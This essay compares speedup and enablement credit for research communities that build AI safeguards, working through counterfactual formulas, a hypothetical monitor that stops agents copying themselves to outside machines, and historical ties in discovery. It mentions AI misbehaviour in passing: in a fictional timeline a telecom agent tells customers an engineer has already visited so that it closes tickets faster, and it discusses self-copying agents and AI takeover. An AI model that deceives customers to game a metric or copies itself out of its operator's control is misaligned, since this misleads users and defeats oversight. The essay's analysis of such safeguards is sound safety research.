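# Speedup and enablement: two ways to credit a research community for AI safeguards

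## Two ways of crediting a research community

Speedup and enablement are two ways to credit a research community for an AI safeguard. The community earns speedup credit if the safeguard arrived earlier than it would have without the community, and enablement credit if the safeguard would otherwise not have existed or would have taken a different form. Both depend on what would have happened if the community's work had been absent and everyone else had reacted to its absence. Nobody can observe this, but funders and researchers argue about it because the answer bears on whose work deserves money and effort next.

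Most of the safeguards in dispute apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A company builds such a model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, whether a recipe or a threat. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples or ratings that the company has chosen. It makes the model answer questions and refuse some requests. The company then deploys the model by making it available to users, usually with other software around it.

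A safeguard is a technique, test or rule that makes bad behaviour or misuse less likely or less harmful. Some safeguards are built into the model by fine-tuning. Others work outside it, such as a filter that checks each request and blocks some of them. Tests before release are also safeguards, as are company rules about what happens if a model fails them. A published method protects nobody until a developer applies it, so the relevant date is when the method is used, not when the paper is published.

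Two communities come up most often in these arguments. Academic machine learning (ML) safety is based mainly in universities. Its researchers study robustness (whether a model keeps working when someone tampers with its input), anomaly detection (recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data) and distribution shift (differences between the training data and the data a model receives in use). The alignment community consists of researchers, in and outside AI companies, whose main worry is that very capable AI will pursue goals nobody intended. Some people belong to both communities, but many who build safeguards belong to neither, such as product engineers, lawyers and moderation teams who want fewer complaints.

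### A quiet timeline, and a reply

In October 2025 Davidmanheim, who writes on LessWrong, a web forum close to the alignment community, published an alternative history called "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In this history Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did much to popularise concern about superhuman AI, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the people who in reality went on to lead DeepMind and OpenAI. The senior AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI's dangers, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

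Language models still arrive, some years late, as a dull product of cloud-computing firms. Nobody budgets for guardrails, because training a model on people's preferences looks expensive and the compliance department can add a blacklist later. In 2025 a telecom company scores its automated agent on how fast it closes tickets, and the agent starts telling customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. Vendors respond to such incidents by selling dashboards. By 2026 some businesses train models on human preferences, which cuts complaints, but vendors market this as "variance control" and avoid the word "safety". A few laboratories pay for research on systems that pursue the wrong objective, because downtime costs them money.

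One commenter thought this far too different from the real world. The commenter's leading guess was that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like ours by 2025, with other people and companies in front and progress perhaps six months to a year behind. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy, the chess computer Deep Blue was widely known, and forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil were giving dates for human-level machines. Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but many people were chasing similar opportunities, and some other combination of them would have done something similar a bit later or less well.

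That is speedup reasoning, which holds that without certain people the same things would happen later. Davidmanheim reasons mostly in terms of enablement, since the quiet world also has safeguards, but different ones. The two positions are closer than they look, though. The commenter estimates a delay of six to twelve months for AI progress as a whole, but gives no estimate for any particular safeguard, and allows that the alternative world would have less concern about doom and less alignment work. The quiet timeline also includes a delay, since businesses eventually adopt preference training.

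In answer, Davidmanheim complained that people treat technology as predetermined, and pointed to solar power, which the world neglected for a couple of decades although it was within reach. This is a weak argument about language models, because in the story they make money from the beginning, which solar power did not. It works better for safeguards, because a protection that no customer asks for can go unused for a long time. Another of the author's replies is more relevant, and describes the same engineering serving a different purpose in each world. Engineers routinely solve problems without any philosophy, and they would surely have found the trick of letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. But they would have treated its mistakes as an error rate to reduce with more tests, and would have seen no reason to design for much more capable models.

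The story makes the disagreement specific enough to sort out, but as its author says outright, it is not evidence for any of this.

### Earlier, absent or different

Speedup credit is how much later the safeguard would have arrived without the community. If companies would otherwise have started training their models on human preferences three years later, and in the same way, the community that developed the method gets three years of credit. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the main effect of most research is to make things happen sooner, and this is the natural assumption for a technique that many groups can anticipate.

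Enablement credit covers two situations. In the first, neither the safeguard nor any substitute would exist without the community. For example, no company in the quiet timeline has promised to stop training if a model proves too dangerous, and no one there has a motive to invent such a promise. In the second, a different safeguard would exist instead. For example, a blacklist of forbidden words does part of the job of a model that has learned to refuse, and it fails on different inputs.

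The line between late and never depends on how long the safeguard would have been useful. If people use a kind of model for ten years, a filter for it that arrives in the eleventh year might as well never arrive. The line between late and different depends on how one describes the safeguard. "Some control on what the model says" would probably have been developed in any world with paying customers, but "a model fine-tuned on human ratings to be helpful and harmless" is much more specific. People can therefore give a community less or more credit by describing its work loosely or in detail. So anyone who claims enablement has to say what the substitute would have been and how much worse (or better) it would have worked.

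### The impact of an idea and the value of its discoverer

The Swedish-German chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772. Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774 and published first. The discovery had an enormous impact on chemistry, but Scheele's making it added little value, because without him the world would have learned of oxygen from Priestley at most two years later. The world might even have lost nothing, since most chemists could not read about Scheele's result until Priestley's was already in print.

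Citation counts measure an idea's impact, but not how long the idea would have taken to appear without the person who had it. The logician Richard Montague used the tools of formal logic to study meaning in ordinary language. Linguists of the time were not using those tools, and without Montague they might not have tried them for a long while. He is less famous than Priestley, but the field he changed may have depended on him far more than chemistry did on either discoverer of oxygen.

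The more people work on the same problem, the more likely it is that the first group to solve it beat the next by only a few months, so a crowded and successful field can have high impact but low value per discovery. However, counting those months leaves out what the runners-up contribute. A group that was about to find a result understands it at once when someone else publishes it, and can take it further. Several groups with a deep grasp of one technique may also reach the next technique sooner than a lone winner would.

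### Contingency as a share of time

Moral philosophers have a more formal way to divide up credit for things that last. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, consider some feature of the world and an event that affects it. Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T the time for which it lasts, given that the event happens. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences the event makes to each. Then:

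Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

When we multiply the three, everything cancels except ΔV, the value the event added. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods when present. The event makes it present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2 because two of the four periods depend on the event, and significance is 9/2, the average value over those two periods. The product is 9, which equals the sum of the added values, 1 and 8.

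Suppose a safeguard, such as a filter, prevents 50 harmful incidents a year, stays in use for 20 years, and would go out of use on the same day no matter who invented it. A research community introduced it two years earlier than company engineers would have. Significance is 50, persistence is 20 and contingency is 2/20, or 0.1, so the community's credit is 50 × 20 × 0.1 = 100 incidents. If the filter had lasted 40 years, contingency would have dropped to 0.05 and the credit would still be 100. Persistence cancels out when contingency is measured as a share of time, so the result is the same as speedup credit, which is 50 incidents a year times two years.

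The notation also covers a safeguard that would never otherwise have existed, by treating "never" as a delay as long as the safeguard's whole life. Contingency is then 1 and the credit is 1,000 incidents. When the delay is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues allow expected values in place of known ones. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody else would ever have built the filter and a 70 per cent chance that others would have built it two years late. The expected extra time is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 years, and the expected credit is 370 incidents, of which 300 come from the 30 per cent chance. Whether the delay was two years or three therefore affects the credit much less than whether the chance of "never" was 30 per cent or 10.

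The basic definitions from MacAskill and colleagues do not fit cases where the community changes a safeguard's form but not its timing. Suppose the safeguard prevents 60 incidents a year, and without the community a cruder one would have prevented 40, starting on the same date and also running for 20 years. The community has then prevented 400 incidents. But if the feature in question is "having a safeguard", ΔT is zero, so contingency is zero and calculating significance requires dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues say that these definitions make most intuitive sense when the event mainly adds time with the feature and does not change the value of the rest of the time, which is not the case here.

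They also sketch an alternative, in which contingency is the share of *value* that depends on the event, ΔV / V. For the safeguard, that is 400 out of 1,200, or one third. For small changes, this version of contingency is the sum of the proportional changes in value per year, duration, and the probability that the feature is present at all. These three changes match the cases above well. A better form raises the value per year, an earlier start adds duration, and a safeguard that might never have existed becomes more probable. The proposers admit that this version makes contingency harder to estimate, because someone has to judge how well the cruder safeguard, which nobody ever built, would have worked.

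### Moving a curve and changing its shape

The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the same contrast in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An *advancement* shifts the whole curve to the left, so everything happens a little sooner. A *gain* lifts the curve by a fixed amount at every point, and an *enhancement* raises it by a fixed proportion. Speedup credit, as used here, corresponds to Ord's advancement and not to his "speed-up", which is a lasting increase in the pace of progress that squeezes the curve horizontally.

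He applies the geometry to humanity's whole future, but it works for anything that accumulates. For example, a family of safeguards might prevent 10 incidents in its first year, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and 40 in the fourth and every year after that. The table shows how three changes would affect the total.

| Change to the curve | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 incidents prevented | 3,940 incidents prevented |
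| Advancement: everything one year sooner | 30 more | 30 more |
| Gain: two more incidents prevented every year | 20 more | 200 more |
| Enhancement: 10 per cent more prevented every year | 34 more | 394 more |

The advancement replaces one year at the starting level (10) with one more year at the final level (40), and the years between cancel out, so it is worth the same over a century as over a decade. In Ord's notation, the value of an advancement is roughly (v_τ − v_0) δt, where v_0 is the level now, v_τ is the level at the end and δt is the length of the shift. The value of a gain or an enhancement, by contrast, keeps growing for as long as the curve continues.

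All this assumes a fixed end date. If the end date moves earlier along with everything else, the year at the final level is lost, and the advancement is worth about −v_0 δt. In the table's example, that means 10 fewer incidents prevented.

So a lasting change of form can be worth many times more than a head start, but it is harder to establish. Ord warns that a supposed gain or enhancement often turns out to be something that would have happened later anyway. If one person hadn't made a scientific discovery, someone else would usually have made it some years later, so the improvement was only temporary. Farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world, looks to Ord like such a case. If other engineers would have reached the better safeguards in the table after five years, the 10 per cent improvement counts only until then and is worth 14 incidents, less than half the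 value of arriving one year early.

Enablement credit stays large only if something keeps the rest of the world from catching up. Ord's main candidate is the lock-in of values, a moment after which the values that guide humanity can no longer change. A technique can be locked in in a more modest sense, when an early form stays in use because later work, tools and habits build on it. Lock-in can preserve a bad form as easily as a good one, and the community that chose a bad form deserves the blame for it.

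### Who is missing, since when, and how others react

The commenter and Davidmanheim imagine removing different people. The comment removes Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement for them. The story removes those two as influences, the worries of Hinton and Russell, three companies, and in effect everyone who took AGI seriously outside science fiction, so its world looks stranger. Any estimate of how much a community contributed depends on first deciding what to remove.

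The smallest unit is one researcher. If only Yudkowsky had been missing, Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman would still have been discussing the risks of advanced AI, and someone on LessWrong guessed that Christiano would have come across the subject too, perhaps more slowly. Others doubt that Yudkowsky's absence would have mattered so little. Effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that later paid for much alignment research, grew partly out of LessWrong, and without the forum it might have focused on other causes. The next unit is an organisation, and most of its staff would have worked somewhere else if it hadn't existed. If a whole community had been missing, there might have been nobody left with the same motive.

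The credits for separate communities do not add up to the credit for all of them together. Suppose the academic and alignment communities both worked on a safeguard. If either had worked alone, the safeguard would have arrived one year later, and if neither had worked on it, ten years later. A funder who looks at each community separately will credit each with only one year and conclude that neither did much, although together they brought the safeguard forward by ten years.

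The date of the removal matters for a similar reason. On the view behind the quiet timeline, removing the alignment community from 2005 onwards would also remove DeepMind and OpenAI. If the removal starts in 2022, the companies remain, along with the papers, the software and many engineers who learned their methods from the people removed. Most of what the community had already started would carry on. Using the later date is therefore a fair way to measure the value of the community's *next* few years of work, but a poor way to measure what it had done up to then.

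The people who remain adapt to the community's absence. Academics move into open problems, companies hire for skills they lack, and public scandals create demand for protections that nobody had wanted to pay for. Another commenter on the quiet timeline suggested a route of this kind, in which a maker of companion chatbots discovers large language models by accident, some of its users come to serious harm, and politicians begin to ask what values the models should have. The commenter conceded that this was unlikely, given how little anyone had done about the chatbots Meta was already running.

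## How moving deadlines change the value of each kind of credit

So far, speedup credit has been the yearly benefit times the years gained, so half a year gained in 2020 counts as much as half a year gained in 2030. That is reasonable for a filter against insulting replies, but it is a poor way to value a safeguard that people must have in place before a particular kind of AI system comes into use.

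A hypothetical monitor watches AI agents on a company's computers and cuts off any agent that starts copying itself to an outside machine. While agents are too weak to do this, the monitor has nothing to catch. Once capable agents are in wide use, it has to work from the first day, because nobody can recall a copy already running somewhere else. The numbers given for this monitor are illustrative, not estimates.

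### The gap formula

Let R be the date when the monitor is ready and in use. Let N be its need date, when agents become capable enough and common enough for companies to need it. The gap is

G = R − N

A positive gap G means the monitor comes too late. Nobody knows the gap in advance, so we describe it with a probability distribution. For simplicity, suppose that a monitor in place by the need date always prevents disaster, and that disaster is certain without one. The chance of disaster is then the chance that G is positive.

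If a community makes the monitor ready d years sooner, every possible gap shrinks by d. The outcome changes only in cases where the monitor would have missed its need date by less than d. For a small d,

fall in the chance of failure ≈ f(0) × d

where f(0) is the probability density of G at zero, a measure of how likely a close finish is.

Suppose that without the community, the monitor is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the deadline to eight years after it. The probability density is then 0.1 per year, and the monitor has an 80 per cent chance of being late. A head start of half a year shifts the range to 2.5 years early to 7.5 years late and cuts that chance to 75 per cent, so it changes the outcome in 5 cases out of 100. In the other 95, the monitor would have been in time anyway (20 cases) or is still late (75).

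How likely a safeguard is to arrive close to its deadline can matter more than the size of the speedup. If the monitor were certain to arrive between a year early and a year late, with every date in that range equally likely, the density would be 0.5 per year, and the same half-year speedup would raise the chance of arriving on time by 25 percentage points. Two communities that each sped up a safeguard by six months may therefore deserve very different credit.

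### When safety research also speeds up AI

The need date can also move, and safety research is one cause. Hobbhahn and Räuker, who compare views on how much acceleration alignment researchers should accept, mention people who stumble on a more efficient way to train models while studying alignment. Keeping such a finding secret only partly helps, because rivals may try harder once they know that something is feasible. EleutherAI, which set out to release an open model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, argued that OpenAI had done more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 when it published the paper.

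Hobbhahn and Räuker estimate from a keyword search that roughly one in a hundred AI papers from 2021 concerned safety. That suggests safety research has a small effect on AI progress as a whole. But safety researchers are unusually interested in the most powerful systems, and Hobbhahn and Räuker suspect that this makes them unusually likely to speed up the development of those systems.

The capability spillover, e, is the number of years by which the community's work brings the need date forward. Taken alone, it widens the gap by e. The monitor's own date may move too, however, because companies often build a protection once their products need it. If agents reach the market sooner, complaints about them start sooner, and so does the engineering. This is demand-led arrival. Let k be the share of the need date's move that the safeguard follows, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then

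fall in the chance of failure ≈ f(0) × [d − (1 − k)e]

With a direct head start of half a year and a spillover of 0.2 years, the monitor's numbers are as follows.

| Demand-led arrival (k) | Monitor ready sooner by | Need date sooner by | Fall in the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 years | 0.2 years | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 years | 0.2 years | 4 points |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.2 years | 5 points |

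Judged only by when the monitor arrived, the community would get credit for 0.7 years in the bottom row, but 0.2 of those years only keep pace with agents that also came sooner. The work does net harm once e exceeds d / (1 − k), which is half a year of spillover if k is 0 and a full year if k is 0.5. If k is 1, no amount of spillover does harm in this way.

A k close to 1 seems plausible for a filter against embarrassing replies, since customers see those every day. It seems much less plausible for a monitor against self-copying, because no such accident has happened for customers to complain about. People have argued over the real size of e mostly for training on human feedback.

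If e equals d and k is 0, the gap stays the same. This is a small version of what happens when humanity's end date moves earlier along with everything else. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord adds that histories of how progress improved people's lives cannot settle whether the end date would move. Ord does not conclude that faster progress is bad. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, faster progress breaks even at a 10 per cent chance that the end date is fixed, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining ten units balances the certain loss of one.

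### Which technology comes first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development": slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For the monitor, this means making N later or R earlier.

The forum post *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's technological completion conjecture from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research and development effectively stop. Even if this is true, the order in which technologies arrive still matters, though the conjecture may seem to leave only a little credit, all of it for speedup. Whether a vaccine comes a year before an engineered virus or a year after it can determine whether there is a pandemic.

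*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) uses low-emission technology as its model for managing such timing. An earlier version, *Differential technology development*, distinguishes between technologies that reduce another technology's risks and lower-risk substitutes for it. A monitor reduces the risks of AI agents, while a kind of agent that cannot copy itself would be a substitute. A community that made companies adopt this substitute would earn enablement credit even if no monitor ever became available.

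It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that Bostrom's original passage listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate, because it could help the world survive nanotechnology. Few people would list it today, and Nielsen wonders how much such lists reflect the fears of the moment. Many analysts thought that a shield against nuclear missiles, though apparently defensive, would make the country that had it more willing to strike first. Nielsen does not doubt that flame-retardant building materials are protective. The gap formula avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns one safeguard and one threat, but someone still has to estimate e, which may be large for a technique with several uses.

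Researchers whose work advances both alignment and AI often defend it by saying that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, rejects this defence in *A note about differential technological development* because, he argues, some research cannot be hurried. He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can work side by side on 900 of those years, which split into five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which extra staff cannot shorten.

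If AGI is 26 years away, the long pieces finish a year early, so G is −1. If AGI comes two years sooner, G is +1 and the project fails, even if the work that accelerated AGI also completed all 900 of the other person-years. In the formula, k is zero for the long pieces, and a d measured on the short pieces is irrelevant.

One reader objected that engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime, when many people work in parallel. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. That is a fair reply for theories of how minds work, which Soares has in mind for the long pieces. It is less convincing for monitors and filters, and Soares counts observing the behaviour of existing systems among the work that many people can share. Another reader asked for numbers, and thought that the effect on AI's arrival date is often small compared with other effects, such as how the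 people who build AI come to think about risk. The 25 years are also an assumption, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence for how long the longest piece would take.

### When the need date moves for outside reasons

The need date moves mostly for reasons unrelated to the safety community. Suppose a competitor's breakthrough brings capable agents three years sooner and the monitor's date does not move. The gap now runs from +1 to +11 years. The monitor will be late even with the community's half-year speedup, so the speedup gains nothing, though the researchers' work was just as good. If demand also brought the monitor forward by 1.5 years, the range would start at −0.5, and the half-year would again gain 5 points.

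The drop to exactly zero comes from the sharp edges of the invented range. With a bell curve of the same average and spread, the half-year would add about 4 points before the breakthrough and about 1 after it.

Other harms build up gradually. Suppose agents leak customers' files 50 times a year until a monitor is in place, and each leak is a separate harm. Every year without the monitor then adds 50 leaks, whether or not anybody has already missed a deadline. The table gives the value of the same half-year speedup for both kinds of harm.

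| Need date | Gap without the speedup (years) | Self-copying: fall in the chance of failure | Leaks: expected number prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first expected | −2 to +8 | 5 points | 19 |
| Three years earlier | +1 to +11 | none | 25 |
| Three years later | −5 to +5 | 5 points | 12 |
| Nine years later | −11 to −1 | none | none |

For leaks, the speedup is worth more after the competitor's breakthrough, because the agents are now certain to be in use before the monitor is ready. Its value is approximately the yearly harm × the probability that G is above zero × d, with no density term. When the monitor is sure to be late, spillover that brings the agents 0.2 years sooner without changing the monitor's date always causes 10 more leaks.

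Bostrom makes a similar distinction, which Ord takes up, between state risks and transition risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a vulnerable condition, while a transition risk comes from going through a change, however long it takes. People who disagree about whether a few months of speedup matter often have different kinds of risk in mind. The harm from fraud and leaks depends mostly on how long people are exposed, whereas the risk of permanently losing control of an AI system depends on whether safeguards are ready in time.

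With a deadline, speedup is worth most when the need date is far enough away for faster work to meet it, but close enough that the work would otherwise be late. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar range for different reasons. Longer timelines give people time to build up resources and understand the problem better, and also change what the future is worth if AI does not take over. On balance, Forethought guesses that work against AI takeover has most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work towards the shorter end.

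Christiano has asked which techniques developers would actually use if the need date arrived today because a windfall of computing power had pushed machine learning to dangerous levels. He assumed that the windfall would go to the companies that train the largest models, and admitted that this favours research that has changed those companies' practices.

His own answer began with training on human feedback, using the best available evaluations. He expected some help from the discussion of debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge) and of iterated amplification (people use AI assistance to judge work they could not judge alone). Developers would also train models on deliberately difficult inputs, and academic findings on robustness would affect how carefully developers did this. The alignment community's broad arguments about deceptive AI would make staff more likely to notice strange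 behaviour and stop. He saw a modest chance that research into the inner workings of models would expose a serious problem in time.

The question is useful for assessing the current state of safeguards, because a safeguard still two years from completion gets no credit. It is less useful for deciding what to fund next. Christiano was unsure about using it that way because he thinks most research helps mainly by making later research faster, and a sudden windfall leaves no time for later research.

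### What a better form is worth

Now suppose that the community changes the monitor's design and not its date, and drop the assumption that a monitor in place always works. When agents try to copy themselves, the community's monitor fails 20 per cent of the time. The cruder one that company engineers would have built by the same date fails 30 per cent of the time. The better design helps only if it is still in use when companies need it, and the chance of that is, say, 60 per cent. Otherwise some other design replaces both before the need date. Enablement credit is then

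(0.30 − 0.20) × 0.6 = 0.06

or 6 percentage points. If the need date moves closer, other designs have less time to take over. The chance that this one lasts might rise to 90 per cent and the credit to 9 points, provided that the monitor is ready.

That proviso matters because a better monitor is worth no more than a worse one if both come too late. If each design had only a 20 per cent chance of being in time, as in the original example, the 6 points would shrink to 1.2.

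A better design may also take longer to build. Suppose that both designs would stay in use, but the cruder monitor could be ready a year sooner, giving it a 30 per cent chance of being in time, compared with 20 per cent for the better one. The chance of being in time and working is then 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, for the cruder monitor and 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, for the better one. A community that persuaded everyone to wait for the better design would have lowered the chance of having a working monitor in time by 5 percentage points. If the need date were nine years later, both would be in time, and the better design would have an 80 per cent chance of working, compared with 70 per cent for the cruder one. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can therefore disagree about which community did more good, even if they agree on every fact about two safeguards.

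When the harm is irreversible, the two models can give the community the same credit. Suppose that without the community the monitor would have come five years after the need date. The accident would already have happened, so the late monitor would have been no better than none. The community therefore gets the same credit whether its achievement is described as a five-year speedup or as the only monitor there was. For leaks, the two descriptions give very different credit, because a five-year delay allows 250 leaks, while having no monitor for twenty years allows 1,000.

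If companies would have adopted a better design a few years later anyway, it earns credit only for those years. This calculation doesn't work if companies would have become locked in to a worse design. Operators may write their emergency procedures around a crude monitor's alarms, and other firms may sell software that reads its logs. Replacing it could then cost more than any single company is willing to pay, so nobody would install a better monitor invented three years later. In that case, the credit depends much more on how long the lock-in would have lasted than on how many years the invention would have taken.

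Ord mentions saving something irreplaceable from destruction as another benefit that later discoverers cannot take away. A monitor that prevents an irreversible accident provides this benefit even if a rival releases an equally good monitor the following year.

### Safeguards that make deployment look acceptable

So far the need date has moved because AI became more capable. A safeguard can also bring that date forward by making a company willing to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

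Suppose a company won't release its agents if it thinks the chance of a self-copying accident is above 2 per cent. It estimates 10 per cent without the monitor and 1 per cent with it, so it installs the monitor and releases the agents. If the true risk with the monitor is 6 per cent, the monitor has raised the risk from zero to 6 per cent, because the company would not have released the agents without it. But if competition would have forced the release anyway, at a true risk of 20 per cent, the monitor has cut the risk by 14 percentage points. Whether the community deserves praise or blame depends on what the company would have done without the monitor, and the gap formula leaves this out unless e includes releases that the safeguard makes acceptable.

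The objection holds even if a company judges its own safeguard correctly. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. A simple model gives the same result for AI. Let S be the amount of safety work, C the capability that a company deploys, and exp(−C/S) the chance of avoiding disaster. If the company values a good outcome at C and a disaster at zero, it maximises C × exp(−C/S) by choosing C = S. The chance of avoiding disaster is then exp(−1), about 37 per cent, for any amount of safety work, because the company increases capability in proportion to S.

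This extreme result assumes that more capability is always worth having, which is not true of aeroplanes. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes, so early improvements in safety probably increased the number of deaths. But the gains from flying recklessly are limited, and once aeroplanes were in wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer. An AI product with a natural limit to its usefulness should follow the same pattern, though for general-purpose agents that limit may be a long way off.

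Competition can also offset safety gains. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a breakthrough that lets every company align many of its systems cheaply, yet leaves the systems they deploy as risky as before. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which explains the same model, safety improvements may do the most good where companies give safety little attention, because those companies already run their systems at full performance and have no caution left to give up. Where companies do limit performance for safety, a small improvement may lead them to limit it less, and only the largest improvements are sure to help.

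These results come from models, and neither page measures how often companies react this way. If they often do, bringing a mediocre safeguard forward by a few months deserves less credit than its date suggests, and developing a much better form of the safeguard deserves relatively more. Safety tests that can delay a release have the opposite effect, because they move the need date later.

### When AI systems do the research

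AI systems can do a growing share of safety research themselves, which could reduce the credit due to earlier human work. If a large team of AI agents would have built the monitor in two weeks, well before the need date, then a six-month head start by human researchers makes no difference to whether it is ready in time.

*Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on research into AI strategy, recommends postponing work that later researchers will do far better. It roughly guesses that capacity for such research will be 100 times today's in about five years, with a range from a year and a half to fifteen. A commenter calculated that human work on a topic now keeps about half its value if there is an even chance that AI systems will do over a hundred times as much work on it before anyone needs the answer, and a tenth if the chance is 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that AI systems will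 otherwise do no appreciable extra work. The monitor's gain of 5 points would fall to 2.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The commenter thought people could rarely be more than 90 per cent sure of such help, because AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at conceptual work, the best tools might be unavailable to outsiders, or people might need the answer sooner than expected. One of the essay's authors was more confident, and also disliked treating the chance of help as a discount. People working on such a topic now are in effect working for the futures in which the help does not come, so they should ask how much influence they have in those futures. For the monitor, that means estimating f(0) for those futures alone, and it might be higher or lower than 0.1.

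All of this treats human and AI work as interchangeable, which *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls the additive model. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI researchers, so what they understand limits how much of that work they can use. Early human research looks far more valuable under this model. Suppose human understanding is 10 units, AI effort is 100, and another year of human research adds 2 units of understanding. If the two add, the total rises from 110 to 112, or less than 2 per cent. If they multiply, it rises from 1,000 to 1,200, or 20 per cent.

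A critic of the multiplicative model replied that knowing a subject well enough to supervise AI researchers will not be the bottleneck for long. The critic expects developers to be limited instead by their inability to use their strongest models safely, and so prefers work on overseeing AI, which helps with every research problem at once. The multiplicative model's author answered that nobody can measure whether one plan for using an AI model is as safe as another without the scientific progress under discussion. Another reader reported getting useful answers from language models only on subjects that the reader already almost understood. This supports the multiplicative model, but it is one person's experience from 2025, and language models have improved a good deal since. The critic's point also fits a version of the multiplicative model in which better oversight is the human contribution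 that multiplies AI effort.

Even a very large AI workforce may not be able to skip steps that must happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats useful research as limited by whichever is scarcer, effort or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining it. Better ways of running teams of agents ease the second limit. Soares's 25-year pieces of work might therefore take less time, but the reduction would not be proportional to the number of agents, and someone who started on them early would keep some of the credit.

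Programming is at the other extreme. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* advises safety researchers to put off projects that AI will soon make much easier. Its author reviewed the papers he contributed to in 2024 and asked whether each should have been delayed.

There were reasons to delay research even before anyone expected AI to do it. Ord described one, which he called nearsightedness, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell which research will help against it. He thought specific research done then could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work that changed a field's direction or brought more people into it might have ten times as much value if done early. But Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. Twelve of those years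 have passed, and researchers can now test many safeguards on the kind of system they are meant to control, so nearsightedness is now a weaker reason for delay.

The discount for research that future AI could do also has to apply to every field. People sometimes dismiss research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) because aligned AI systems could do it later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that the same reasoning counts against alignment research, since OpenAI's alignment team and others planned to hand much of that work to AI systems. One alignment researcher replied that he does discount alignment research for this reason.

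However, the same post lists reasons for people to do some of the work now. They need practice to recognise good alignment research and to produce examples of it for training AI researchers. Their attempts also provide evidence of how hard the problem is, which bears on whether companies should deploy some systems at all. If each generation of AI systems helps to align the next, people have to supply the starting point. Credit for that starting point is enablement credit. It can be negative, because a mistaken idea of good alignment research could pass from the first generation to all later generations.

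## What happened in other sciences when researchers were lost

The examples so far used invented delays, because nobody has observed a world without the alignment community or academic ML safety. Other sciences offer partial substitutes for that observation. Sometimes two teams finish the same work within weeks of each other, which shows how long the world would have waited without one of them. Sometimes death, persecution or war removes researchers from a field, and their colleagues continue without them.

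### Ties

In 2003 three American teams found that the immune system's killer cells respond well to a second infection only if helper cells were present during the first. One paper appeared in February and the other two in April. Both later teams had submitted their papers before the first was published, so without the first team immunologists would have waited seven more weeks for the result.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal for several researchers to make the same discovery independently. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at a problem, he thought, its solution becomes almost inevitable. Other scholars had collected 148 cases in 1922, Merton had a list of 264, and a list from 1979 has 579, all taken from historians' accounts.

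Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, used a computer program to search for papers by different authors that later scientists consistently cite side by side. Starting from 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals, most of them in the life sciences, it found 578 discoveries that two or more teams had made. The paired papers came out 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 of the 720 pairs appeared in the same issue of the same journal. The first team in such a pair earns very little speedup credit. But the program discarded pairs whose publication years differed by more than one, so the average describes close ties, not discoveries in general.

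A list of ties also cannot show how common ties are, because it leaves out work that only one team was doing. Structural biology has a nearly complete record. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it secret until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) counted a race whenever a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5 per cent of all projects. The runner-up already had a finished result, so the winner's speedup was a matter of months.

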